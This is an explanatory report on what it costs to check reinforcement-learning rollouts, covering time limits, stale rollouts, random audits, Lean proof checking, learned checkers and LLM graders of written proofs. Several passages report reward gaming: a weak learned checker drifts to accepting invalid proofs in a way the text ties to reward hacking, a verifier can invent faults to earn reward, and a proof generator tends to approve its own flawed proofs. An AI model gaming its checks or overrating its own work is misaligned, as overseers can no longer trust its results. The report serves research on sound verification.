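The formula uses average costs, but in synchronous training the wait depends on the slowest check, because the update can't start until every rollout in the step has a score. Suppose 999 checks in 1,000 take one second and the other takes ten minutes. The average is 1.6 seconds, but a step with 1,024 checks has a 64% chance of including at least one slow check. Most steps would therefore take at least ten minutes, even with a separate processor for every check.

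Developers therefore set time limits. Gao and colleagues stopped each program after 30 seconds, and the programs for about 5% of tasks reached that limit. If the other 95% took a second each, the 5% would use about 60% of the processor time and receive no reward. With a 14-billion-parameter model, they found that scoring initially took 13% of the time for a step on programming tasks. They then sped up generation by postponing the tasks that produced very long responses and running them together in occasional separate steps. Because generation took less time, scoring's share of the time rose to nearly 22%.

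A checker with a time limit can reject a correct answer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* treats a timeout as a failure to verify, so a valid Dafny program that needs 31 seconds under a 30-second limit gets the same result as an invalid one. Long arguments tend to take longer to check, so these errors are probably most common on the hardest tasks.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, measured how often this happens in competitive programming. They took programs that had failed for exceeding a time or memory limit and reran them with 100 times as much time. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test. After further review, the team reclassified 5% to 32% of the original failures as incorrect programs because they had bugs that the limit had hidden. Speed is part of the task in programming contests, so rejecting a correct but slow program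 there is often right, but it would be a false negative for a developer who only wants a correct result.

Zheng and colleagues also trained separate models with and without the large test inputs that expose slow programs. The models trained with these inputs wrote fewer slow programs but, on hard problems, more incorrect ones. The share of problems solved was nearly the same.

Some systems adjust the limit to the task. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) allows three times the running time of a reference solution, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. Gao and colleagues instead base the limit on the slowest correct answer so far:

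limit = min(max(2 s, 1.5 × slowest correct time), 30 s)

If the slowest correct program so far has taken 4 seconds on a test, the next program is allowed 6 seconds. This limit stops hopeless programs early, but it also fails a correct program that needs 7 seconds. Because that program never finishes, it can't raise the limit for later programs that use the same approach.

### Scoring in the background

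Running checks in parallel can raise costs if the extra hardware sits idle. Gao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved for a judging model averaged about 23% utilisation, because the judge worked on small batches. They put the judge on the same GPUs as the model being trained.

Caching reduces the computation needed for checking. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* stores verdicts within a step, so an agent that resubmits an unchanged program doesn't trigger a second verification. This helps only when answers repeat exactly. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) instead reuses part of the computation when its checker, a model that can read images, answers several yes-or-no questions about each generated picture. The checker processes the picture once, and each further question adds only about 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a one-token answer.

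The same system avoids much of the remaining delay by dividing each batch into four parts, so the checker can score one part while the model generates the next. Because the update waits for all the scores, the model still learns from its own latest rollouts, but any check still running when generation ends delays the update. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) allows more time for checking by applying each update one step later, so CPU workers can score one batch while the GPUs generate the next.

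Slower checks return their verdicts later. In the worked example, suppose a new batch starts every 82.4 seconds, the time Kim and colleagues needed for generation. If each 200-GPU-minute check runs on one GPU, its verdict arrives about 146 batches later. Keeping up would take about 149,000 GPUs for checking, compared with the 8 that generate the rollouts. With the 200-GPU-second check, the verdict would arrive between two and three batches later, and checking would take about 2,500 GPUs.

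While a rollout waits for a slow check, other updates change the model. The rollout becomes stale because it shows what an older version of the model did, and reinforcing it may not be the right correction for the current one. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures staleness as the average number of updates between generating a rollout's tokens and using them in training. If version 10 of a model writes half a response, version 12 writes the rest, and training uses it at version 15, the halves are 5 and 3 updates old, so the staleness is 4. One of those updates is the average lag built up during writing. The other three come from waiting after the response is finished, and a slow check lengthens that wait.

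In their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, allowing more staleness slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of 8 updates. Discarding some of the stalest rollouts whenever a surplus built up let them match the results of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Discarding rollouts makes sense when they take little compute, but it makes less sense when each has already used 200 GPU-seconds on a check.

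Staleness can also make training collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how many updates passed before the system that generates rollouts received a fresh copy of the model. The largest safe learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was roughly inversely proportional to that number. Among the runs that collapsed, a lower learning rate delayed the collapse proportionally, so a run could still be unstable after a long stretch of rising rewards.

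Corrections for stale data can help a lot. With rollouts 16 updates old, the method in *GAC* (2026) reached 53.7% average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 53.8% for synchronous training. Other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower. At 32 updates, uncorrected GRPO collapsed while the corrected version stayed stable. But a delay of 146 batches, with one update per batch, is more than four times as long as 32 updates.

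### How much a verdict teaches

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries less when the result is easy to predict. If a share p of attempts pass, the average information per verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For groups of eight rollouts, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives this as 1 bit per rollout when four pass, 0.81 when two pass and 0.54 when one passes. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 0.011 bits. With the 200-GPU-second check, getting one bit at that rate takes nearly 5 GPU-hours, compared with 200 GPU-seconds at a pass rate of one half.

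The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses an estimate of about 3 bits of information per token for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text would provide 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token rollout with a pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one. The blog post *bits per sample* adds that if each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, a model that starts with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 will spend most of its training at pass rates where each verdict provides very little information.

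The number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight candidates. But a single bit can distinguish a perfect candidate from a poor one. A model that can already produce several approaches to a problem may need very little information to start favoring the one that works.

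GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that all get the same score. If each attempt passes with probability p, this happens to a group of eight with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. That is under 1% when half of attempts pass, 34% when one in eight passes and 92% when one in 100 passes. If every task in the worked example had a 1% pass rate, about 945 of the 1,024 checks per step would produce no learning signal. At the middle figure for GPU time per check, those checks would use 52 of the 57 GPU-hours.

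A common remedy is to test extra tasks and keep only those where the model's attempts have mixed results. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 times as many tasks as it needs and scores 16 attempts at each before choosing which to keep. This is reasonable when checking only means running a query. In the worked example, testing 12 times as many tasks would increase checking time from 57 to 683 GPU-hours per step.

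*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids much of this by predicting each task's pass rate before generating anything and keeping the tasks of medium difficulty. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) instead generates responses in stages and stops once one is correct. If every response fails, an earlier correct response to the same task can replace one of them. This saves checks on easy tasks, but each stage has to wait for the previous stage's checks to finish, so a 200-minute check would cause long delays.

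An expensive check may also be able to provide more information than pass or fail. For example, the number of tests passed out of 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits, and counting them costs nothing extra if the check runs all the tests anyway.

### Checking only some of the rollouts

A developer can also generate more candidates than the budget allows it to check, rank them with a score that is easy to compute, and check only the best. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that no universal formula gives the number to generate and the number to check, because both depend on how well the ranking picks out valid candidates.

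Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of a 10,000-unit budget, checking one takes 100, and 1% of candidates are valid. Checking every candidate covers 99 of them and finds about one valid answer. Generating candidates in groups of ten and checking only the top-ranked one in each group covers 91 groups. This finds 8.7 valid answers with a perfect ranking, which always puts a valid candidate first if there is one, and 0.9 with a useless ranking. At this ρ, even a mediocre ranking is worth trying. If a check took only 0.01 units, checking every candidate would find 99 valid answers, and the perfect ranking would find only 96 because so much of the budget would go to generating candidates that nobody checks.

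Ranking works well for finding good answers, but in training it lets the cheap score's mistakes influence what the model learns. Random audits can remove this bias. Give each rollout a cheap score s, and with probability q also run the expensive check, which returns the true verdict v. The reward is s for a rollout without an audit, and for one with an audit it is

s + (v − s) / q

The average reward equals the true verdict v, however wrong the cheap score s is. Suppose a wrong answer has a true verdict of 0 but a cheap score of 0.9, and audits happen one time in ten. The reward is 0.9 without an audit and 0.9 − 9 = −8.1 with one, so the average is 0.

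With q = 0.1, the full checks in the middle row of the table would fall from 57 to 5.7 GPU-hours per step, but the rewards would become noisy. Their variance around the true verdict is (v − s)² × (1 − q) / q, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 in this example. It would be 0.3 if the score s were off by only 0.1, so audits save the most when s is already accurate. The auditor can check doubtful rollouts more often, as long as every rollout has some chance of an audit and the formula uses that rollout's own q.

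A developer who wants unbiased updates from this method would have to make a small change to GRPO and stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because the audits' noise enters the divisor. Subtracting the group's average reward is still fine, since the corrected rewards average out to the right values.

### Searching without training

Reinforcement learning uses checks to make the model better at later tasks. If the developer only needs to solve one problem, it may be cheaper to leave the model's parameters alone and keep sampling until an answer passes. With a 1% pass rate, this takes 100 checks on average, while a single training step in the worked example takes 1,024. The developer can also put earlier attempts and their full results into the model's prompt, so that the model can use an error message in its next attempt without a parameter update.

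Training reduces the total number of checks only if there are enough similar tasks. Suppose the 250-step run, with its 256,000 checks, raises the pass rate from 1% to 10%. Solving a task by repeated sampling then takes 10 checks instead of 100, so the run has to be followed by about 2,800 tasks before the 90 checks saved on each add up to the number used in training. Few developers will have that many tasks to solve if each check takes 200 GPU-minutes, but if each takes one CPU-second, the number of checks hardly matters.

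Search also wastes rollouts when the goal is many different discoveries, because an AI model that doesn't change tends to find the same answers again. In Avestimehr and colleagues' mathematical model, if the probability of the j-th most likely valid answer falls as j^(−α), finding D different answers takes a number of rollouts proportional to D^α. With α = 1.5, doubling the number of discoveries takes about 2.8 times as many rollouts. The developer pays to check every repeated answer unless a cache recognises it.

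Search also needs a checker every time someone wants an answer. A trained model keeps what it has learned and can answer when no checker is available, for instance when a user asks for a program but has no tests for it.

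## What does it cost to check a formal proof?

A program can check a formal proof without an answer key, tests or an expert. The AI provers discussed here write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof means compiling a program. In one recent training run, Lean took more than a minute on fewer than 4% of proofs, yet the GPUs spent 40% of every step waiting for results.

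### How Lean reaches a verdict

Lean handles a candidate proof in three stages:

1. Import. Lean loads the library that the proof relies on, usually Mathlib, a large collection of definitions and theorems. Starting Lean afresh for every proof would repeat this each time, so training systems keep copies of Lean running with the library already loaded.
2. Elaboration. The proof is mostly a list of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "combine these inequalities". Lean runs them in order, and each one replaces the current goal with simpler goals until none is left. A one-word tactic can set off a long search. The result is a proof term, which spells out every logical step.
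3. Kernel check. The kernel, a small program, confirms that the term obeys the rules of Lean's logic. Tactics may contain bugs, but a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug too.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) includes a failed proof attempt that illustrates elaboration. The task is to show that if 3/2/3 = x/10 for a real number x, then x = 5. The attempt starts with the claim that 3/2/3 = 1/2 but doesn't specify the kind of number, so Lean assumes whole numbers, for which division rounds down. Both sides equal 0, and the step passes. The next tactic tries to substitute this result into the original equation, but that equation is about real numbers, so Lean finds nothing to replace and reports an error.

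The kernel accounts for little of the time it takes to check a proof. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Mario Carneiro, a Mathlib maintainer, estimates that rechecking the whole library with the kernel takes about 5–10% as long as building it. On Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests and times alternative kernels, the official kernel needs 33.7 minutes of processor time for Mathlib and the fastest needs 63 seconds. The fastest also correctly rejected all 97 invalid test proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. But if the kernel takes at most a tenth of the time, even an instant one would barely shorten a check. Most of the remaining time goes to elaboration, because Lean has to repeat the searches that the tactics call for.

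### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying the translation.

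OpenAI gives no separate figure for checking the proof. Lean Kernel Arena's tests include a file named navier-stokes-euler, which appears to contain this proof and OpenAI's companion result on the Euler equations. The official kernel checks the file in 11.2 minutes of processor time, and the fastest alternative kernel takes about 16 seconds. If the official kernel accounts for 5–10% of the total time, as it does for Mathlib, a full check would take two to four hours on one core.

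That is a guess, but a tenfold error would hardly matter. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the agents' output cost $1.3 million. At the prices used earlier, four hours on one core cost 16 cents. Measured in money, ρ is therefore about one ten-millionth.

The 17 hours of translation count as either checking or production, depending on what the answer is. If the answer is the written proof, the translation is part of checking it, and ρ in elapsed time is 0.19. If the answer is the Lean file, the translation is part of producing it, as the 20 person-years of proof were for seL4, and ρ is close to zero.

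### Sixty-four workers and eight GPUs

Training a prover requires checking thousands of proofs, with each batch checked before the next model update. Milikic and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with GRPO on eight GPUs. In each step, the prover generated 1,024 proofs, eight for each of 128 problems. Sixty-four Lean workers, each checking one proof at a time, then scored them with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Scoring took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step. Generating the proofs and updating the model took the remaining 630 seconds.

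If each worker kept one core busy throughout, a check used 26 core-seconds on average. With 50 cores priced the same as one GPU, that is worth about half a GPU-second, while generation and updating took 4.9 GPU-seconds per proof. So ρ is about 0.1 in money but 0.67 in elapsed time. Both ratios are a little low because the 630 seconds include the update. These checks are expensive because eight GPUs sit idle for seven minutes, which adds 3.3 GPU-seconds per proof, about six times the price of the check itself.

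### Predicting Lean's verdicts

Milikic and colleagues used the idle GPUs to run a learned checker. It consists of two models trained on 4.84 million Lean programs, each labelled with Lean's verdict and messages. One model estimates the probability that a proof is valid, and the checker rejects any proof below 0.5. The other model then copies out each remaining proof, inserting the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The checker accepts a proof if the copy reaches the end with no predicted error. The software triples the copying speed by guessing the next eight tokens from the original proof, so the model only has to confirm them.

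The two-stage checker agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs by three public provers. Rejecting every proof would have agreed with Lean on 59.2%, the share that were invalid. The checker accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs, which implies it also accepted about 19% of the invalid ones.

During training, Lean and the learned checker start on each batch at the same time. The learned checker finishes in 90 seconds on average, and by then Lean has checked about 43% of the proofs. The system keeps Lean's results, uses the learned checker's predictions for the rest and cancels Lean's unfinished checks. These hybrid rewards cut the step from 1,050 to 720 seconds, or by about 31%.

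A developer could save the same time without a learned checker by shortening Lean's time limit. A limit of 13 seconds per proof also brings scoring down to about 90 seconds, so the team used that as a control. They trained the same prover under each condition for about 170 steps, one pass through 21,800 problems, and then tested it on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition and school problems in Lean. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the prover solves in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share that it solves at least once in 32 attempts.

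| Rewards | Step time | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 53.8 ± 0.6% | 72.8 ± 0.3% |
| Lean, 60 s limit | 1,050 s | 62.4 ± 0.6% | 71.3 ± 0.8% |
| Hybrid | 720 s | 62.2 ± 0.8% | 72.4 ± 0.4% |
| Lean, 13 s limit | 720 s | 59.8 ± 0.6% | 69.7 ± 1.1% |

Hybrid rewards did as well as full Lean checks on pass@1, while the 13-second limit lowered the score by 2.6 points. The ± figures come from testing the same trained model several times, so they don't include variation between training runs. The team repeated only the hybrid run, which scored 62.7% and 72.1% the second time. The control's deficit is much larger than the difference between the two hybrid runs. The hybrid's 1.1-point lead on pass@32 is less certain.

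The verdicts that Lean returned in time made a difference. When the team trained on predictions alone, pass@1 reached only 59.0%.

The learned checker costs more to run than Lean. It uses 720 GPU-seconds per batch (90 seconds on eight GPUs), while the full Lean check uses processor time worth about 540 GPU-seconds. The learned checker saves money only because the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Training its two models took 728 GPU-hours, and a run with hybrid rewards takes about 270 GPU-hours instead of 400, so the developer needs about six runs to recover the compute. That estimate excludes labelling 4.84 million programs, which would take 64 Lean workers between 10 and 67 days at speeds the team measured elsewhere.

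### Valid proofs that time out and invalid ones that pass

A time limit produces false negatives when valid proofs are slow to check. Milikic and colleagues reran Lean on 870 proofs that had timed out at 60 seconds, this time allowing up to 600 seconds for each. Lean finished checking 797 of them, of which 463 (58.1%) were valid. Those 463 were about 3% of all the valid proofs in the sample. The learned checker accepted 371 of the 463, so it can recognize valid proofs that time out in Lean.

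The learned checker more often makes the opposite mistake, accepting invalid proofs, and it got worse as the prover changed. It accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs after 25 steps, 25.7% after 125, and 28.9% after 250. Lean overrode some of these errors, since it still supplied about 43% of the verdicts. The scores in the table come from around step 170, so they don't show whether the later errors would have held the prover back.

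Weaker checkers did much worse. With the first of the two models alone, the false positive rate rose from 37.0% to 74.1%. A classifier with 395 million parameters ended up accepting 99.6% of invalid proofs, and its prover scored 48.4% on pass@1, lower than before training. This happened even though about a third of the proofs received real verdicts, and the pattern fits reward hacking.

A learned checker can't add false positives if it only decides which proofs Lean checks first. The team simulated this with attempts at ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems on which only 9% of attempts were valid. Among problems with at least one valid attempt, checking the top-ranked attempt found a valid proof for 57.2%, compared with 47.9% for an attempt chosen at random. With eight checks per problem, the gap narrowed to 89.6% against 87.7%. The advantage is small, and it is largest when a developer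 can run very few checks.

### Why the same cost can be negligible

In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) describe a system they built that uses the compiler's error messages to repair failed Lean proofs. They call the cost of compilation "negligible relative to model inference" and credit this to the Kimina Lean Server, which runs many copies of Lean in parallel.

The server explains little of the disagreement. When Milikic and colleagues tested it on 10,000 proofs, it was only 8.4% faster than their own software, with 64 workers for each. Hardware matters more. Their 64 workers took up the largest processor allocation readily available on a shared university cluster. Kimina-Prover Preview reports using 640 cores to check proofs in training, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reports using thousands for proof search.

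The 1,024 checks in a batch take at most 26,880 core-seconds in total, or 42 seconds on each of 640 cores. A slow proof that starts last could add up to 60 seconds, so Lean could finish in about 100 seconds, nearly as fast as the learned checker and without its errors. However, 640 cores cost as much as 12.8 GPUs at the assumed prices, so reserving them for an eight-GPU run would more than double its hardware bill. A large developer could share the cores among several runs.

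Going from 64 to 96 workers raised the team's throughput by less than 1%, which seems to count against this estimate. The team takes this as a sign that the slowest checks determine the overall speed. But with a 60-second limit, a single slow check can't stretch a batch to 420 seconds. The added workers may have been competing for the same cores.

Checking time also depends on the proofs themselves. With 64 workers, the team's software averaged 0.18 seconds of elapsed time per proof on a public collection of proofs, 0.41 seconds in training, and 1.20 seconds on the output of the three public provers, where the time limit was 180 seconds. The machines and time limits differed, so the proofs' length and difficulty explain only part of this nearly sevenfold range.

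The ratio also depends on the work of generating a proof. The 32-billion-parameter prover in *Compile to Compress* generated between about 3,000 and 12,000 tokens per attempt on average, depending on the benchmark and on whether it was repairing earlier attempts. Generating 12,000 tokens with a model of that size takes roughly 48 times as much computation as generating 1,000 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The same Lean check could therefore be trivial next to the larger model's computation but substantial next to the smaller model's.

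The two teams also used Lean's verdicts for different purposes. Li and colleagues measured the cost of searching for proofs with a trained model. During a search, the model can attempt other problems while Lean checks one proof, so a slow check needn't leave the GPUs idle. In synchronous training, the update has to wait until the whole batch has been checked.

### When a shorter limit helps

The 13-second limit did harm, but Kim and Yun (2026) found in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that a fairly short limit can help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it, so too few earned a reward. The 15-second limit was best overall, and limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

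Their explanation is that a limit steers the model towards concise proofs. Their prover writes Lean code without first reasoning in ordinary language, so a longer output is a longer proof, which takes more time to check and has more places for errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from other effects of the limit.

The two results are compatible. Kim and Yun compared 15 seconds with 30, while Milikic and colleagues compared 13 seconds with 60. In the second comparison, the shorter limit cut scoring from 420 seconds to 90, so the workers had been spending most of their time on checks that had already run for 13 seconds. That limit may have been too short for that prover, as Kim and Yun found 5 seconds to be for theirs. The final test also allowed 180 seconds per proof, so a valid proof that took 100 seconds to check would count as a success there but would have received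 no reward in training.

A good time limit therefore depends on how long the model's valid proofs take to check on the developer's own machines. Developers can directly estimate how many valid proofs a limit rejects by rechecking a sample of timeouts with a much longer limit, as Milikic and colleagues did.

Kim and Yun also trained their prover on the location of the first error, which Lean reports when a proof fails. In addition to the usual pass-or-fail reward, they gave a small penalty (−0.05) for each tactic before the first error and a larger one (−0.1) for every tactic from there on. With 64 attempts per problem, the prover solved 59.2% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with about 57.9% when it learned from pass-or-fail rewards alone. The extra signal takes almost no extra computation, since Lean has to run the tactics anyway.

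### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In the failed attempt described earlier, the claim that 3/2/3 = 1/2 was true under whole-number division with rounding, but had nothing to do with the problem. The same mistake in a theorem's statement would make Lean check the wrong theorem. If a translator accidentally writes two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and a prover can "solve" the problem in a line or two.

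Training systems guard against some of this. Lean compiles a proof containing "sorry", a placeholder for a missing argument, and gives only a warning. Milikic and colleagues therefore reject proofs that use "sorry" or add new axioms, and they check that each proof establishes the theorem in the dataset and not an easier one. But the theorem in the dataset can be stated incorrectly. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports eight incorrectly formalized statements in miniF2F, the benchmark behind most of the scores in this section. The researchers noticed the errors because their prover behaved inconsistently on intermediate goals.

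Checking a written proof in Lean adds the risk that the translation follows a different argument. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made small changes to written proofs and used seven models to translate them. Some changes introduced an error, such as replacing the correct step 2x = 14 with 2x = 16. A faithful translation would keep the error so that Lean could catch it, but the models often restored the correct step. Lean may then accept the translation even though the written proof is wrong. Gui and colleagues therefore score whether a translation compiles and whether it matches the written proof as separate measures, and use a language model to judge the match.

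Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof of the Navier–Stokes result. He also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. That theorem concerns a procedure that would work on every text, so a mathematician can still compare a single statement with its translation. The Lean theorem also holds even if its proof differs from the written one, and if the formal statement correctly expresses the result, any valid formal proof is enough to establish it. But the Lean proof then doesn't support the written argument, so readers who want to rely on that argument have to check it themselves.

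To trust the theorem, someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually far shorter than the proof, but reading them takes human time. If an expert spent five minutes on each of the 21,800 problems in Milikic and colleagues' training set, the review would take about 1,800 hours. At $50 an hour it would cost about $91,000, while the 400 GPU-hours of the Lean-only run cost $800 at $2 each. The review would be a setup cost, like writing an answer key. Milikic and colleagues kept only problems that a prover had solved at least once, which removes statements that are impossible to prove but not provable ones that mean something other than the original problem.

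## What does it cost to check reasoning written in ordinary language?

A program can't compile an argument written in prose. When the answer to a problem is a number, a developer can compare it to the correct answer with very little effort, but that doesn't check the reasoning.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. Grading only the final answer would reward a model for the same step. Many tasks, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, also have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often call flawed proofs valid.

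### What a grade costs

Four undergraduates needed about 90 hours to label 864 proofs for *ProofVerifier* (2026), with two people judging each proof and a third settling disagreements. That is just over six minutes per proof, or about $5 at $50 an hour. At the same speed, people would need about 550,000 hours to produce the 5.3 million verdicts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed.

Human graders are also an imperfect reference. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked 48 solutions to problems from the US mathematical olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 language models in the study matched the human grades as closely as the annotators matched each other.

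Models are far cheaper. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), grading 200 proofs eight times each with a small OpenAI model cost $30.07, or 1.9 cents per grade. A more careful method, which rewrites each proof as separate blocks and checks them one at a time, cost $264.24, or 16.5 cents per grade, which is still about a thirtieth of what the undergraduates would cost.

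Prices like these make it possible to train models on written proofs. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on batches of 1,024 proof attempts, each up to 50,000 tokens long. A second model graded every attempt against a marking scheme that a third model had written in advance for that problem. They chose a grader with 20 billion parameters because it was faster than one with 120 billion and did nearly as well. The smaller grader uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, about as many as the model being trained has. If it writes 3,900 tokens per grade, the average for the 1.9-cent grades, and an attempt takes 40,000 tokens, ρ is about 0.1.

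### A grader, and a second model to check it

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in prose and grades them. To build it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier model write solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the solutions. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.

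The team used these scores to train a verifier by reinforcement learning. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and ends with a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns 0.5. Writing out the reasons before the verdict makes this a form of generative verification. It takes more computation than producing a score directly, but developers can improve it in the same ways as any other written reasoning, for instance by sampling several analyses.

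This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof goes wrong at its ninth step. A verifier that invents a fault in the third step and gives the proof 0 earns the full reward. To close the loophole, experts also scored the quality of the analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the verdict. Its score, R_meta, became an extra factor in the verifier's reward:

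R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The higher rating is weak evidence that the analyses improved, because the meta-verifier also supplied the rewards used in training.

The proof generator came next. It writes a proof followed by an analysis of its own work, including a score s′. The verifier scores the proof, which gives s, and the generator earns

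R = R_format × [0.76 s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta]

The table assumes that the layout is right and that R_meta is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming it is correct, and a still higher reward for repairing it. The team added the second reward term because a generator that had to write and assess a proof in one response tended to approve it, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

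As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new labelled examples. Experts were taking longer and longer to produce them. The team replaced them with this procedure:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives m opinions. The analysis stands if most of them support it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
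4. If no analysis reports a fault that stands, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the data set.

With n = 16 and m = 5, for example, labelling one proof takes up to 96 calls. At 1.9 cents per call, that costs $1.82, about a third of what the undergraduates would cost. The procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate. The procedure is weakest at step 4, where a flawed proof gets a perfect score if all the analyses miss the same fault. The next verifier then learns to accept proofs like it.

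### Half a million checks for one problem

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a search that used far more checking than training did. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof for each pair. This produces 512 new proofs per round. If each gets 64 analyses, a round adds 32,768 checks, and the maximum of 16 rounds brings the total to about 528,000. The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

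At 1.9 cents per check, the first 4,096 checks would cost about $78 and the full search about $10,000 per problem. DeepSeek's checks probably cost more, because its model is much larger than the one that price is based on. Each proof gets 64 analyses, so ρ, the ratio of computation spent checking to computation spent producing, is above 1 if an analysis takes more than 1/64 of the computation of a proof.

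Mathematicians who assessed the best proofs from this search found that the model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded its answers to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

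Two other results rely only on scores from the model's own verifier. On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 IMO, its scores rose with more rounds of self-correction. The comparison with other models is less reliable, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained on rewards from this line of verifiers and the other models had not.

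### Why it is easier to confirm a fault than to find one

The automatic labelling depends on the meta-verifier's task being easier than the verifier's. To find a fault in a 40-step proof, a reader may have to examine every step and also notice whether a case is missing. A reader given the objection "step 9 divides by x, which may be zero" has only one thing to check. A specific objection works like a short certificate that the proof is wrong, but nothing comparably short certifies that a prose proof is right. Debate between models also relies on faults being easier to check than to find.

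In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judge either whole solutions to research-level problems or specific objections to those solutions, with 15 votes on each item. The probability that a randomly chosen bad item scored worse than a randomly chosen good one was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for objections, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Part of the gap may come from the labelling, since people labelled the solutions and a stronger model labelled the objections. Checking objections also catches only the errors that somebody has already found.

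### What 64 passes are worth

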